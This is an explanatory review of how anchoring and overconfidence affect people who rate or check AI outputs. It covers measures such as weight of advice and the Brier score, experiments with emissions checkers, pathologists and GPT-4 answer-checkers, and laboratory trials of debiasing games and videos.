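# Training to reduce anchoring and overconfidence in people who rate AI outputs

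## What anchoring and overconfidence are, and how they are measured in raters

A rater is a person who scores, compares, checks or labels the output of an AI system. In scoring, she might read a chatbot's answer and rate its accuracy from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, she sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In checking, she accepts or changes a label that an AI system has proposed, such as "this post is spam" or "this scan shows a tumour". Checking always involves an AI suggestion, meaning a score, label or answer from an AI system that the rater sees before she decides. Scoring and comparison involve one whenever the developer shows her an automated grader's output first.

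Developers train models on some of these verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots, a second model learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Other verdicts are used to evaluate systems, either to decide which of two versions is better or as reference labels for marking later systems. Where an AI system assists with a live decision, the label a person has checked largely determines the outcome, such as whether a post is removed or a patient has surgery. In all these uses, the human verdict is worth paying for only to the extent that it adds something the AI system did not supply.

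Anchoring and overconfidence are errors of judgement that make human ratings less useful. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first value or answer one sees. Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants, and a rater who is wrong but sure gives nobody a reason to recheck the item. Psychologists studied both errors for decades before people began rating chatbots, mostly using quiz questions and numerical estimates, and their measures can be applied to raters with some adjustments. Debiasing training is instruction or practice meant to make a person less prone to such errors, and whether it works depends a good deal on the measure used.

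### Anchoring

In the standard experiment, two groups answer the same question after seeing different numbers. People who first say whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles then give larger estimates of its length than people who first compare it with 70 miles. Tversky and Kahneman brought the effect to wide attention in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They produced their numbers by spinning a wheel, so participants had no reason to treat them as hints.

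Cheek, Coe-Odess and Schwartz (2015), in *What have I just done?*, showed undergraduates 20 anagrams, one card at a time, and then asked how many there had been. One group first said whether the number was more or less than 30, and their estimates averaged 22.48. Another group first compared it with 10, and their estimates averaged 17.84. A third group saw no anchor and averaged 19.86.

To put such results on a common scale, psychologists use the anchoring index, which goes back to Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995):

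anchoring index = (median estimate of the high-anchor group − median estimate of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. In the anagram study, the index is (22.48 − 17.84) ÷ (30 − 10), or about 0.23, using means instead of medians. To measure anchoring in raters, one could show half of them an AI score of 8 for an essay and the other half a score of 4 for the same essay. If the raters' median scores were 6.5 and 5, the index would be 1.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.38.

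The index depends heavily on the choice of anchors. When Cheek and colleagues asked people how many of 22 easy sums they had solved, anchors of 11 and 33 produced mean estimates 12.7 apart. With absurd anchors set much further apart, the low one a negative number, the mean estimates were only 4.4 apart. The index divides the gap between estimates by the gap between anchors, so two studies of equally suggestible people can produce very different indices. Jacowitz and Kahneman dealt with this by first collecting estimates from a separate group that saw no anchors, then setting the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. An unanchored group also shows how much each anchor moved the estimates, which the index alone doesn't. With anchors of 11 and 33, people who saw the low anchor answered much like people who saw none (16.46 against 15.87), so nearly all the movement came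 from the high anchor.

### Weight of advice

An AI suggestion usually contains information, unlike a number from a spinning wheel, which deserves no weight. A decent AI system's suggestion deserves some weight, and a rater who ignored it would often do worse. So an anchoring index above zero in a study with AI scores is not by itself evidence of an error.

The index also describes groups, whereas a trainer wants to know how far this rater moved on this item. Weight of advice does that. It requires a first estimate, which the rater makes before she sees the suggestion, and a final one:

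weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A rater who gives an answer 4 out of 10, sees an AI score of 8 and settles on 5 has a weight of advice of (5 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she kept her first score, and 1 means that she adopted the AI's. The weight would be −0.5 if she moved away from the AI's score to 2, and 1.5 if she overshot it to 10. If her first score equals the AI's, the formula divides by zero and the item is excluded.

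*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists working with AI, cites a rule of thumb that giving advice a weight of about 0.5 is rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. It also cites earlier findings that people on average move only about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners judging cancer risk with an AI system moved about 54%. The rule of thumb fits a judge and an adviser of roughly equal skill. A weight of 0.5 is too high for a rater who is more skilled in the field than the model, and may be too low for a novice. A weight of advice is therefore evidence of anchoring only when we also know something about whether the rater or the model tends to be right.

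Researchers handle values below 0 or above 1 differently, which matters when comparing studies. Some clip them to the nearest limit, which Rosbach and colleagues point out can mask how strong the effect is. Others divide the absolute shift from the first estimate by the sum of that shift and the remaining absolute distance to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it discards direction. With a first estimate of 4 and advice of 8, a rater who ends on 7 scores 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75, and a rater who overshoots to 10 scores 6 ÷ (6 + 2), also 0.75.

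Anchoring is harder to measure when raters see the suggestion straight away, because they never make a first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches unaided, then judge the same patches two weeks later with an AI prediction shown. The wait keeps the first answers from being fresh in memory, but it also means that some of the change is normal variation in how a person judges the same image twice. A good analysis has to separate that variation from the AI's influence.

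### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that are all called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against other people, as when a student thinks her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate, and it usually shows up as too narrow a range. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the range contains the true value less than half the time.

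On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, both tendencies reverse. Moore and Healy explain this pattern by the limited information people have, without assuming that they are vain. Suppose a rater expects to get about 70 of 100 verdicts right, but the batch is hard and she gets 50. She has only an imprecise sense of how she did, so she sensibly leans on her prior expectation and guesses 60, which overestimates her score by 10. She knows even less about how the other raters did, so her guess for them stays closer to 70, perhaps at 65, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. If the batch is easy and she and the others get 90, the same reasoning leads her to guess 80 for herself and 75 for them, so she underestimates her score and thinks she did better than they did.

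This can mislead anyone testing a training course, because if the test after training is easier than the test before it, overestimation will fall even if the course had no effect. Perceptronics' *The Psychology of Confidence*, the final report of a research project for the US Navy that ran from 1980 to 1983, describes a case of this mistake. One team had found that people were less overconfident about future events than about past facts, but the future events were also easier to get right. When the project's own researchers matched the two sets for difficulty, the difference almost vanished.

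### Calibration and the Brier score

Most studies of raters' confidence will ask, after each verdict, how likely it is to be correct. Calibration is the agreement between those stated probabilities and the share of judgements that prove correct. Of all the verdicts that a well-calibrated rater gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The plainest summary of a departure from this is

overconfidence = mean confidence − share correct

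Perceptronics describes a typical result as mean confidence of 80% with 65% of answers correct, which is 15 points of overconfidence. The errors were worst at the top of the scale, where people who said they were 100% certain might be right 80% of the time.

If a rater gives five verdicts with confidences of 90%, 90%, 80%, 70% and 70%, and three of them are correct, her mean confidence is 80% and her accuracy is 60%, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

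The Brier score measures the error in each verdict's confidence separately, then averages the errors. Each error is the squared difference between the rater's confidence, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. The same five verdicts give squared errors of 0.01, 0.81, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.288. That is worse than the 0.25 the rater would have scored by always answering "50%", though five verdicts is a very small batch.

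It makes sense to report both overconfidence and the Brier score, because each can mislead on its own. Imagine a rater who is 60% confident on half her items and always right on them, and 100% confident on the other half and right on 60% of them. Her mean confidence and her share correct are both 80%, so her overconfidence is zero, even though she is less confident on the items she always gets right. Her Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.16 that a rater with the same accuracy would get by saying "80%" every time. But the Brier score mixes calibration with skill. A perfectly calibrated rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.24, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 0.09, so a fall in the score after training might mean only that the trainees had learned the task.

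Another weakness of the simple difference is that people can improve it by lowering every number they give. In one study that Perceptronics describes, eight academic experts on overconfidence answered 500 general-knowledge questions alongside untrained people. The experts knew about the bias and overcorrected, so they were underconfident on average, but their confidence still varied far too little with the difficulty of the questions. A rater who has learned to say 80% where she used to say 90% may also have no better idea which of her verdicts are likely to be wrong.

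Confidence ratings on single items also cannot separate two of the three errors. Moore and Healy argue that a person who is too sure of one answer is both overestimating her performance and claiming too much precision for her knowledge. Researchers can separate the two by asking her, at the end of a batch, how many verdicts she got right and how probable she thinks each possible total is.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

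Weight of advice measures how far a rater moves toward a suggestion, so it does not apply when the rater can only accept or reject a label. Researchers usually measure two error rates instead. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI suggestions the rater accepts, and under-reliance is the share of correct ones the rater rejects. Both require known answers, so researchers often use planted-error items, in which they have deliberately made the AI suggestion wrong.

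A hypothetical example shows the need for both. A rater checks 100 AI labels, 80 right and 20 wrong, before and again after a training course.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 15% |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 84 | 80 |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 82% |
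| Overconfidence | 6 points | 2 points |

After the course, the rater makes 20 mistakes instead of 16. She has become more suspicious of every label, so she rejects four more wrong labels but also eight more right ones. She would have got the same 80 verdicts correct by accepting every label without reading it. The course would still look like a success in a study that reported only over-reliance and overconfidence.

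Whether the course helped her depends on how often the AI is wrong. If half the labels had been wrong and her two error rates had changed in the same way, her accuracy would have risen from 67.5% to 72.5%. Trials that plant many errors to measure over-reliance precisely can therefore make general suspicion look like skill, though the same suspicion would do harm on ordinary work with a more accurate system. The answer also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting a wrong label is more than twice as bad as rejecting a right one, the course helped her even when 80 labels in 100 are right.

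With one rater and 20 wrong labels, a fall from 12 acceptances to 8 could easily be luck, as could a four-point change in overconfidence over 100 verdicts. Real trials need many raters or many items. They also benefit from recording each rater's verdict without the AI, because this rater would have made some of the same errors even if she had not seen the 12 wrong labels she accepted. Rosbach and colleagues therefore count only the cases in which a person was right alone and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. This measure is stricter than over-reliance and better at identifying errors caused by the suggestion.

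### Fischhoff's four training procedures

Much of the later work on training starts from a scheme by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on the Navy project. He sorted remedies for bias by where they place the fault. If the task is at fault, one can clarify the instructions or raise the stakes. If the fault lies in a mismatch between person and task, one can restructure the task, for example by making people list reasons why they might be wrong. If the person is at fault but can improve, there are four things to try, each more demanding than the one before:

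1. Warn people that the bias exists.
2. Teach them its direction.
3. Give them feedback on their own judgements.
4. Give extended feedback with coaching.

For a rater, the first might be a note in the guidelines that AI scores can sway her. The second would add that her scores are likely to end up too close to the AI's. In the third, she would finish a practice batch and then see her own figures, such as the 60% over-reliance and the 90% confidence in the example above. The fourth would repeat this over several batches while someone taught her a countermeasure, such as writing down her own verdict before she looks at the AI's suggestion.

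Perceptronics reports that simply warning people against overconfidence did not reduce it, but intensive programmes with personal feedback improved performance. Explanation also seems to have little effect. In one of the project's experiments, detailed instruction in what confidence judgements mean and how the researchers would score them had no observable effect.

Few courses use one procedure alone, which makes it hard to tell which part of a course produced its effect. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared a video of about 30 minutes with a serious game (a computer game built to teach) of about 60 minutes. The video explained each bias and its direction and suggested ways to counter it. The game used all four procedures. It provoked the bias in the player, showed her how strongly she had exhibited it and gave her practice. But it also taught rules of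 logic and statistics that the video left out, so any advantage of the game over the video combines the effects of feedback, extra content and twice the time.

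## How AI suggestions affect untrained raters

Training people to resist AI suggestions can prevent only the errors that those suggestions cause. In recent experiments, untrained people accepted many wrong suggestions, but some had sensible reasons for doing so, and others would probably have made the same mistake without AI. These cases call for different training, and an overall error rate doesn't distinguish between them.

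### Checking figures from emissions reports

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers in the United States to check figures on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and either accepted the figure or marked it as wrong. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The researchers had in fact prepared the suggestions by hand, copying the kinds of mistake that language models had made on such tables. Experts had provided the right answers.

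The researchers used the first three tables to give people an impression of the AI. Half the people saw three right suggestions and half saw three wrong ones. The researchers scored only the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. They also randomly varied whether people had to type in the right figure when they marked one as wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee.

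People correctly accepted or rejected about two-thirds of the seven suggestions. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 43% and rejecting every one 57%, so people were doing some checking, but they did not do much better than if they had rejected everything.

People who saw three wrong suggestions in a row early on went on to accept and reject later ones much as everyone else did. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table on its own. Many people may also have missed the early errors and so had no reason to revise their opinion. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, perhaps because it was small and hard to win, or because people were already doing as well as they could. The journal version of *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports the same two null results.

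People who had to type in a correction marked fewer suggestions as wrong than people who only had to click, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer right figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw data (68% against 66%), but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for age, attitudes and other traits. The extra work seems to have made people less likely to object, but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. A manager who counted only the missed errors would conclude that these raters had become careless and might send them for training, when changing the form would help more.

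Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The half with less favourable views of AI marked more suggestions as wrong. They caught more of the errors, wrongly rejected more of the correct figures, and were more accurate overall. The 1,554 people who had not taken the survey performed much like the half with more favourable views.

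The study does not show that trainers should make raters more sceptical. Four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong, and general suspicion helps at that error rate but would not help with a more accurate system. The researchers also did not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed from the others in ways that training could not reproduce.

The results for different types of error are more useful to a trainer. When the suggestion contained a slip such as two confused digits, 82% of people caught it. About 77% caught a figure that came from the wrong year or the wrong scope. But when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, only 31% caught it. The suggestion for one table was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know that there are two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of people accepted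 it.

Over-reliance cannot explain that last result, and it may explain only part of the 31%. A person who does not know the rule might well have picked the same wrong figure without the suggestion. Every group in the experiment saw suggestions, so the results cannot show how many of the missed errors the suggestions caused.

### Pathologists with and without AI

Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts judge the same 20 images, first alone and then with an AI system's numerical estimate in view. The system was real, and its estimates were very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the others. With both sets of answers, the researchers could measure automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output, separately from anchoring.

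To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because one method of DNA sequencing requires at least that share. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been correct alone followed the AI to the wrong side, which the researchers counted as automation bias. In another 29, an expert moved from the wrong side to the correct one because of the AI's figure.

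The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The share must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled the expert.

The researchers measured anchoring across the whole percentage scale, counting any movement towards the AI's figure. This measure and the one for automation bias can give different results. An expert who first says 40%, sees an AI figure of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway to the AI's figure, but shows no automation bias because all three figures are above 25%. If the true value is 20%, an expert who goes from 24% to 26% after seeing an AI figure of 30% has moved only two points, but this counts as a full case of automation bias.

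To estimate the AI's influence, Rosbach and colleagues modeled the experts' aided estimates as a weighted mix of the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The first estimate got a weight of 0.55 and the AI's figure 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its figure was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The experts apparently had some sense of when to rely on the AI, but its less accurate figures still influenced them.

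The AI's advice reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. However, more of their estimates crossed the 25% line in the wrong direction than in the right one. Which result matters more depends on whether the laboratory uses the percentage itself or only the verdict about the test.

Time pressure raised the weight experts gave the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48. Automation bias occurred in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without time pressure, but the mean error in those cases grew from 19.4 to 27.8 points under time pressure. With so few cases, that increase could easily be chance. Experts relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone, though the effect of confidence was small.

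The main weakness is that no group did the second round without AI, so nobody can separate the AI's influence from the normal variation between two judgements of the same image. Such variation probably explains some of the 38 cases.

The missing group also affects the anchoring weights. The AI's figures and an expert's second estimates both track the true tumour content to some extent, so they would tend to correlate even if the expert had never seen the AI's figures. The regression would then show some AI influence where there was none. The weight of 0.74 is especially doubtful. On images where the AI was more accurate than the expert, the expert's first estimate will often have been unusually bad, and a second would tend to be nearer the truth with or without advice.

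### Confidence in right and wrong answers

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tracked people's confidence as they checked an AI system's answers. The study was about scalable oversight, the search for ways for people to judge the output of AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers and was on a topic most people know little about (contract law, evidence law, surgery or the artificial language Lojban).

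For each question, participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer and reasoning from GPT-4, a 2023 language model, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave final ones. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, and the researchers had told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

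Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, whether the answer was right or wrong. Over the whole process, confidence rose less for wrong answers. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that people gave GPT-4's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right. A later group, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, also became more confident in wrong answers after their research, according to the extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025).

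The extended version also reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each discussed four questions with an older model, GPT-3.5, and did no online research. The shift towards the model's answer would have taken someone from 50% confidence in that answer to about 82% when the model was right, and to about 69% when it was wrong. Half of the participants first read arguments from the model for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's choice and did better on the questions it got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

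The list of research questions in the main study did not help. Compared with people who didn't have the list, those who did raised their confidence less when the answer was right and no less when it was wrong. Experts later reviewed the lists for GPT-4's twelve wrong answers and judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

This research did not improve average accuracy. Participants got 74% of questions right without the list and 73% with it. Accepting every answer would have got them 75% and saved each of them about 16 hours. Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two beat all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of them. This group was very small and not randomly assigned, but the narrower spread among people who saw GPT-4's answers is what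 one would expect if those answers pulled both strong and weak participants towards 75%.

Recchia and colleagues describe the growth in confidence as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. In written explanations, participants often said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and had taken this as a sign that it was right.

That reasoning is partly sound. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a rater who researches its answers catches 30% of the wrong ones and never finds reason to doubt a right one. If she finds no error in an answer, she should raise her confidence in it from 75% to 81%. If she finds one, she should drop her confidence to zero. Her average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57%, even though she becomes surer of the 70% she didn't catch.

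It was reasonable for participants to become more confident after reading GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong, because they knew GPT-4 was usually right. The further rise in confidence after they did research is harder to justify, because properly weighed research should on average lower confidence in wrong answers. But GPT-4 gave only twelve wrong answers, and the web pages on those topics may have been misleading. Participants may also have trusted GPT-4 too little at first and corrected this during their research.

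Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers. In a study from Aalto University in Finland, people who used AI also overrated their own performance, and those with more AI literacy overrated it more. A general course on how AI works may therefore not reduce overconfidence, though this correlation does not show that such a course would do harm.

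The pathologists' confidence also rose when they had the AI's figures, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Their estimates improved too, so the rise doesn't by itself show overconfidence. To judge whether a rating of 4 is too high, we would need to know how often estimates with that rating are correct.

### When is agreement an error?

Researchers often call the pull of a suggestion anchoring, whether or not people would have been wise to ignore it. In an early study of anchoring in chatbot ratings, *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 online workers to rate the readability and coherence of chatbot replies, using any numbers they liked. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When both questions were on one screen, the average rating was 58.92 without the reference and 72.94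 with it. When the questions were on separate screens, the averages were 61.25 and 69.02.

The reference was not an AI suggestion about the reply being rated, and it also showed people what the numbers meant. Without it, one worker might give a 60 and another a 90 to express the same opinion. Some of the increase may therefore come from people adopting a common scale, which is a good reason to use a reference.

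Santhanam and colleagues also found that the reference generally increased agreement among workers. With separate screens, their measure of agreement on coherence rose from 0.15 to 0.73, although agreement on readability fell slightly. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement can overstate quality when everyone has seen the same suggestion, because people who rely on it will also agree about its mistakes. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data, so they could miss these shared errors.

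In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured anchoring as agreement with an AI system. Their 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, based on facts such as absences and past failures. The workers first practised on 15 students with feedback, and the researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate. The workers then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction in view. For eight of these students, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction. Workers had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student.

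For the eight students with planted AI errors, people disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. For the other students, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time reduces anchoring.

They reason that a person combines her prior expectations, the facts of the case and the AI's prediction, and that anchoring means giving the prediction more weight than it deserves. Excess weight does make her agree with the AI more often, but frequent agreement does not by itself show excess weight. She will also agree often if the prediction deserves a lot of weight, or if she has learned little from the facts. Separating these explanations requires knowing how often an unbiased person would agree, and the experiment does not provide that baseline.

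Jason Collins, a behavioural economist, objects that deferring to a usually accurate adviser may be reasonable, and that it looks the same as anchoring in the data. The numbers in the experiment support his objection. Suppose a student's record makes a fail look 70% likely, but the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 85% of the time and its prediction counts as independent evidence, a pass is now about 71% likely, and the worker should agree with the AI. Workers could not have known that the researchers had reversed the prediction, or that only 58.3% of the predictions they saw in the test were correct.

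The effect of time does not prove bias, because an unbiased person would also disagree with the AI more often when given more time. A person can take in less about a student in ten seconds than in 25, so she has better reason to rely on the AI when she has only ten. Rastogi and colleagues adopt a theory in which people stop adjusting early as a rational trade-off between accuracy and effort, which makes "bias" an awkward word for it. The experiment does show that people with more time catch more errors of a kind they are able to catch.

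### Designs that can tell anchoring from sensible deference

Comparing a rater's estimates before and after she sees the AI's suggestion shows how far she moved, but whether she moved too far depends on how accurate she and the AI are. If her errors are typically 15 points, the AI's are typically 10, and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate weighted average gives the AI's estimate a weight of about 0.7. A rater who gave it 0.44 would be relying on it too little. The design also needs some people who make both estimates without AI. Committing to a first estimate may make people less swayed by the suggestion, so the study could find less anchoring than occurs in ordinary work.

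Any movement towards an uninformative anchor, such as a number from Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, is an error, so there is no question of how much weight the anchor deserves. The rater must know that the score is random, because it would be reasonable to use a score she believed came from a competent system. But random scores are unlike anything in a rater's normal work, and someone who tends to follow them may still handle real suggestions well.

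Planted-error items resemble the actual rating work more closely, but they need a comparison with people who judge the same items unaided. If 90% of unaided raters get an item right and only 60% do so when they see a wrong suggestion, the suggestion has misled about 30 in every 100. If only 31% get it right with or without the suggestion, the item itself is hard. The study must also include correct suggestions in a realistic proportion, so that raters who distrust suggestions in general don't appear skilled, and it must tell raters truthfully how accurate the AI is.

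None of the experiments described above meets all these conditions. Beck and colleagues planted errors but had no group working without AI. Rosbach and colleagues collected first estimates but had nobody repeat the task without AI, and Recchia and colleagues had only ten people work without it. The studies show that AI suggestions change people's answers, sometimes from right to wrong, but they don't reliably measure how much of that change is error that debiasing training could correct.

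This affects what a course should teach. Raters who give a suggestion more weight than its record justifies need practice in holding on to their own first verdict. That practice would do little for the people who missed the errors about emissions rules, because they needed to learn the rules. A general warning against AI suggestions might only have led them to reject more correct figures. Rastogi and colleagues' workers misjudged the AI's accuracy, and simply telling them the true figure could have corrected that. Recchia and colleagues' participants would have benefited from learning to consider how likely a search was to find an error, if there was one, before taking an unsuccessful search as support for an answer.

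## Laboratory trials of games, videos and workshops against anchoring

Some of the best-known work on training people to reduce anchoring began with intelligence analysts. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a programme called Sirius. It paid researchers to test whether training could lastingly reduce six biases, including anchoring, that it believed affect every kind of intelligence analysis. Morewedge and colleagues, who worked under the programme, open their paper with the case of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, in which a presidential commission concluded in 2005 that analysts had discounted evidence that did not fit the prevailing theory.

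The team built two serious games, each aimed at three of the six biases, and IARPA produced a training video to go with each game. The second game, *Missing: The Final Secret*, covers anchoring.

### One episode of the game

The player and a character called Terry run a news blog and investigate a crime together. *The Use of Theory in Designing a Serious Game* (Barton, Symborski and colleagues, 2016) describes the first of the three episodes, in which Terry is wondering whether the blog needs a Facebook app. Terry mentions spending about 30 hours a month on Facebook by phone, asks the player whether the average mobile user spends more or less time than that, and then asks for an estimate in hours. The designers took 11 hours as the right answer, and the game records more anchoring the closer the player's estimate is to 30.

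The episode ends with an "after-action review". An expert first explains anchoring in a two- to three-minute video. The player then watches a clip of her conversation with Terry, sees the estimate she gave and learns whether it showed bias. The designers did not want players to become defensive, so they praised players for unbiased answers ("Great job! You avoided bias") but wrote only that biased answers "might" have shown bias.

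Next the player learns to notice that there is an anchor, work out in which direction the truth probably lies, and move further from the anchor than she thinks she should. She also learns to look for other relevant information. Finally she answers practice questions of the same form, with feedback after each. Players who give biased answers get more questions, up to 16 in all.

These countermeasures follow from two explanations of anchoring. When somebody else supplies a number, people tend to think of facts that fit it and give those facts too much weight in their estimate. Thinking of reasons why the number might be wrong brings other facts to mind. People can also supply their own anchor, as when they estimate the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water. They know they have to adjust but usually stop too soon, so they are advised to adjust further than feels right.

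Only part of the game is about anchoring. In the first episode, only Terry's question deals with it. Two other questions provoke errors of representativeness, which means judging how likely something is by how typical it seems, and one provokes social projection, the assumption that other people share one's own views.

### The game against the video

In their second experiment, Morewedge and colleagues recruited 269 people in Pittsburgh, most of them with some college education. They excluded 31, mainly for failing attention checks. The remaining 238 had been randomly assigned to play the game (156) or watch the video (82). Everyone took a test of the three biases just before and just after the training. Twelve weeks later, 192 of them took a third test online (126 from the game group and 66 from the video group). The researchers wrote three versions of the test so that nobody saw the same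 question twice, and varied the order of the versions from person to person.

They report the improvements as d, the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of people's improvements. By a common convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| | Game, at once | Game, 12 weeks | Video, at once | Video, 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
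| Social projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| All three biases | 1.74 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 1.07 |

Both groups improved on anchoring and kept most of the improvement for 12 weeks. The game and video groups did not differ significantly on anchoring at either test. The game's overall advantage came from social projection, where the game group did better at both tests, and representativeness, where it did better at the first.

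The d values for the game and the video are not directly comparable, because each depends on how much the improvements varied within that group. On representativeness, the video has the higher d, but when the researchers adjusted for people's scores before training, those who had played the game were significantly less biased immediately afterwards. The overall values are almost equal, at 1.74 and 1.75, although the game cut overall bias by 32% and the video by 26%. The video's d of 0.80 on anchoring is therefore not evidence that it worked better than the game.

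Learning about a bias and avoiding it turned out to be partly separate. The researchers also tested whether people could tell which bias a short story illustrated. On a scale from 0 to 100, the game group rose from 36 to 63 and the video group from 39 to 74, so the video was better at teaching people to recognise biases, even though it was no better at reducing any of them. After 12 weeks both groups had fallen back to about 51. (For the game's effect on this knowledge after 12 weeks, Morewedge and colleagues give a d of 1.05, but Barton and colleagues, describing the same experiment, give 0.66. The higher value is identical to the one for representativeness and may be a copying error.)

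### What a noisy test can show

The anchoring test was not very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when people who do well on some questions of a test also do well on the others. For the anchoring questions it was 0.60 before training, 0.52 just after and 0.62 at the end, below the 0.7 that psychologists often ask for. For the representativeness questions it was between 0.86 and 0.93. One might therefore want to dismiss the anchoring result because the test measured mostly noise.

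That would be a mistake. Random error makes some people's scores too high and others' too low, so it widens the spread of scores without moving the average in either direction. Since a standardised effect has the spread in its denominator, random error makes the effect look smaller:

observed effect ≈ true effect × √reliability

This version of the formula applies when the denominator is the standard deviation of the scores. With a reliability of 0.55, a true effect of 0.95 would appear as about 0.70. Morewedge and colleagues instead divided by the standard deviation of the improvements. Each improvement contains the random error of two tests, so their figures may well understate the true effect by more. Their average improvement across 238 people was clear enough that it is very unlikely to be noise.

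Reliability also depends on who takes the test. If everyone in a group is about equally prone to anchoring, there are few real differences between people to make their answers correlate across questions, so alpha will be low. The same questions could still show a drop in everyone's anchoring.

The low figures do make one person's score too uncertain for a trainer to use in deciding which trainees still need help. The tie between the game and the video is also weaker evidence of equal effectiveness than it seems, because noise makes real differences harder to detect. Even with a perfect test, a comparison of groups of 156 and 82 could easily fail to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation.

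Low alpha may also mean that the questions measure several things. Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) used what appears to be the same 54 questions in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*. They report that each version of the test has 14 questions that ask for a number when there is an anchor. In the other four, people predict how happy they would be in some future situation, then revise the prediction after thinking about what they would do all day. A person could be good at one type of question and bad at the other, and an average improvement doesn't show which type people improved on.

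However, alpha does not detect errors that shift everyone's scores in the same direction, and the experiment's design could have introduced such an error.

### Training or practice?

People in the Pittsburgh experiment had already answered 18 anchoring questions on the first test when they took the second. They knew what such questions looked like and may have guessed their purpose. If that alone made people better at them, both groups would have improved by about the same amount, which is what happened. Random assignment makes the comparison between the game and the video fair, but it can't separate the effect of either from the effect of taking a test twice. That would have required a group that took both tests without any training.

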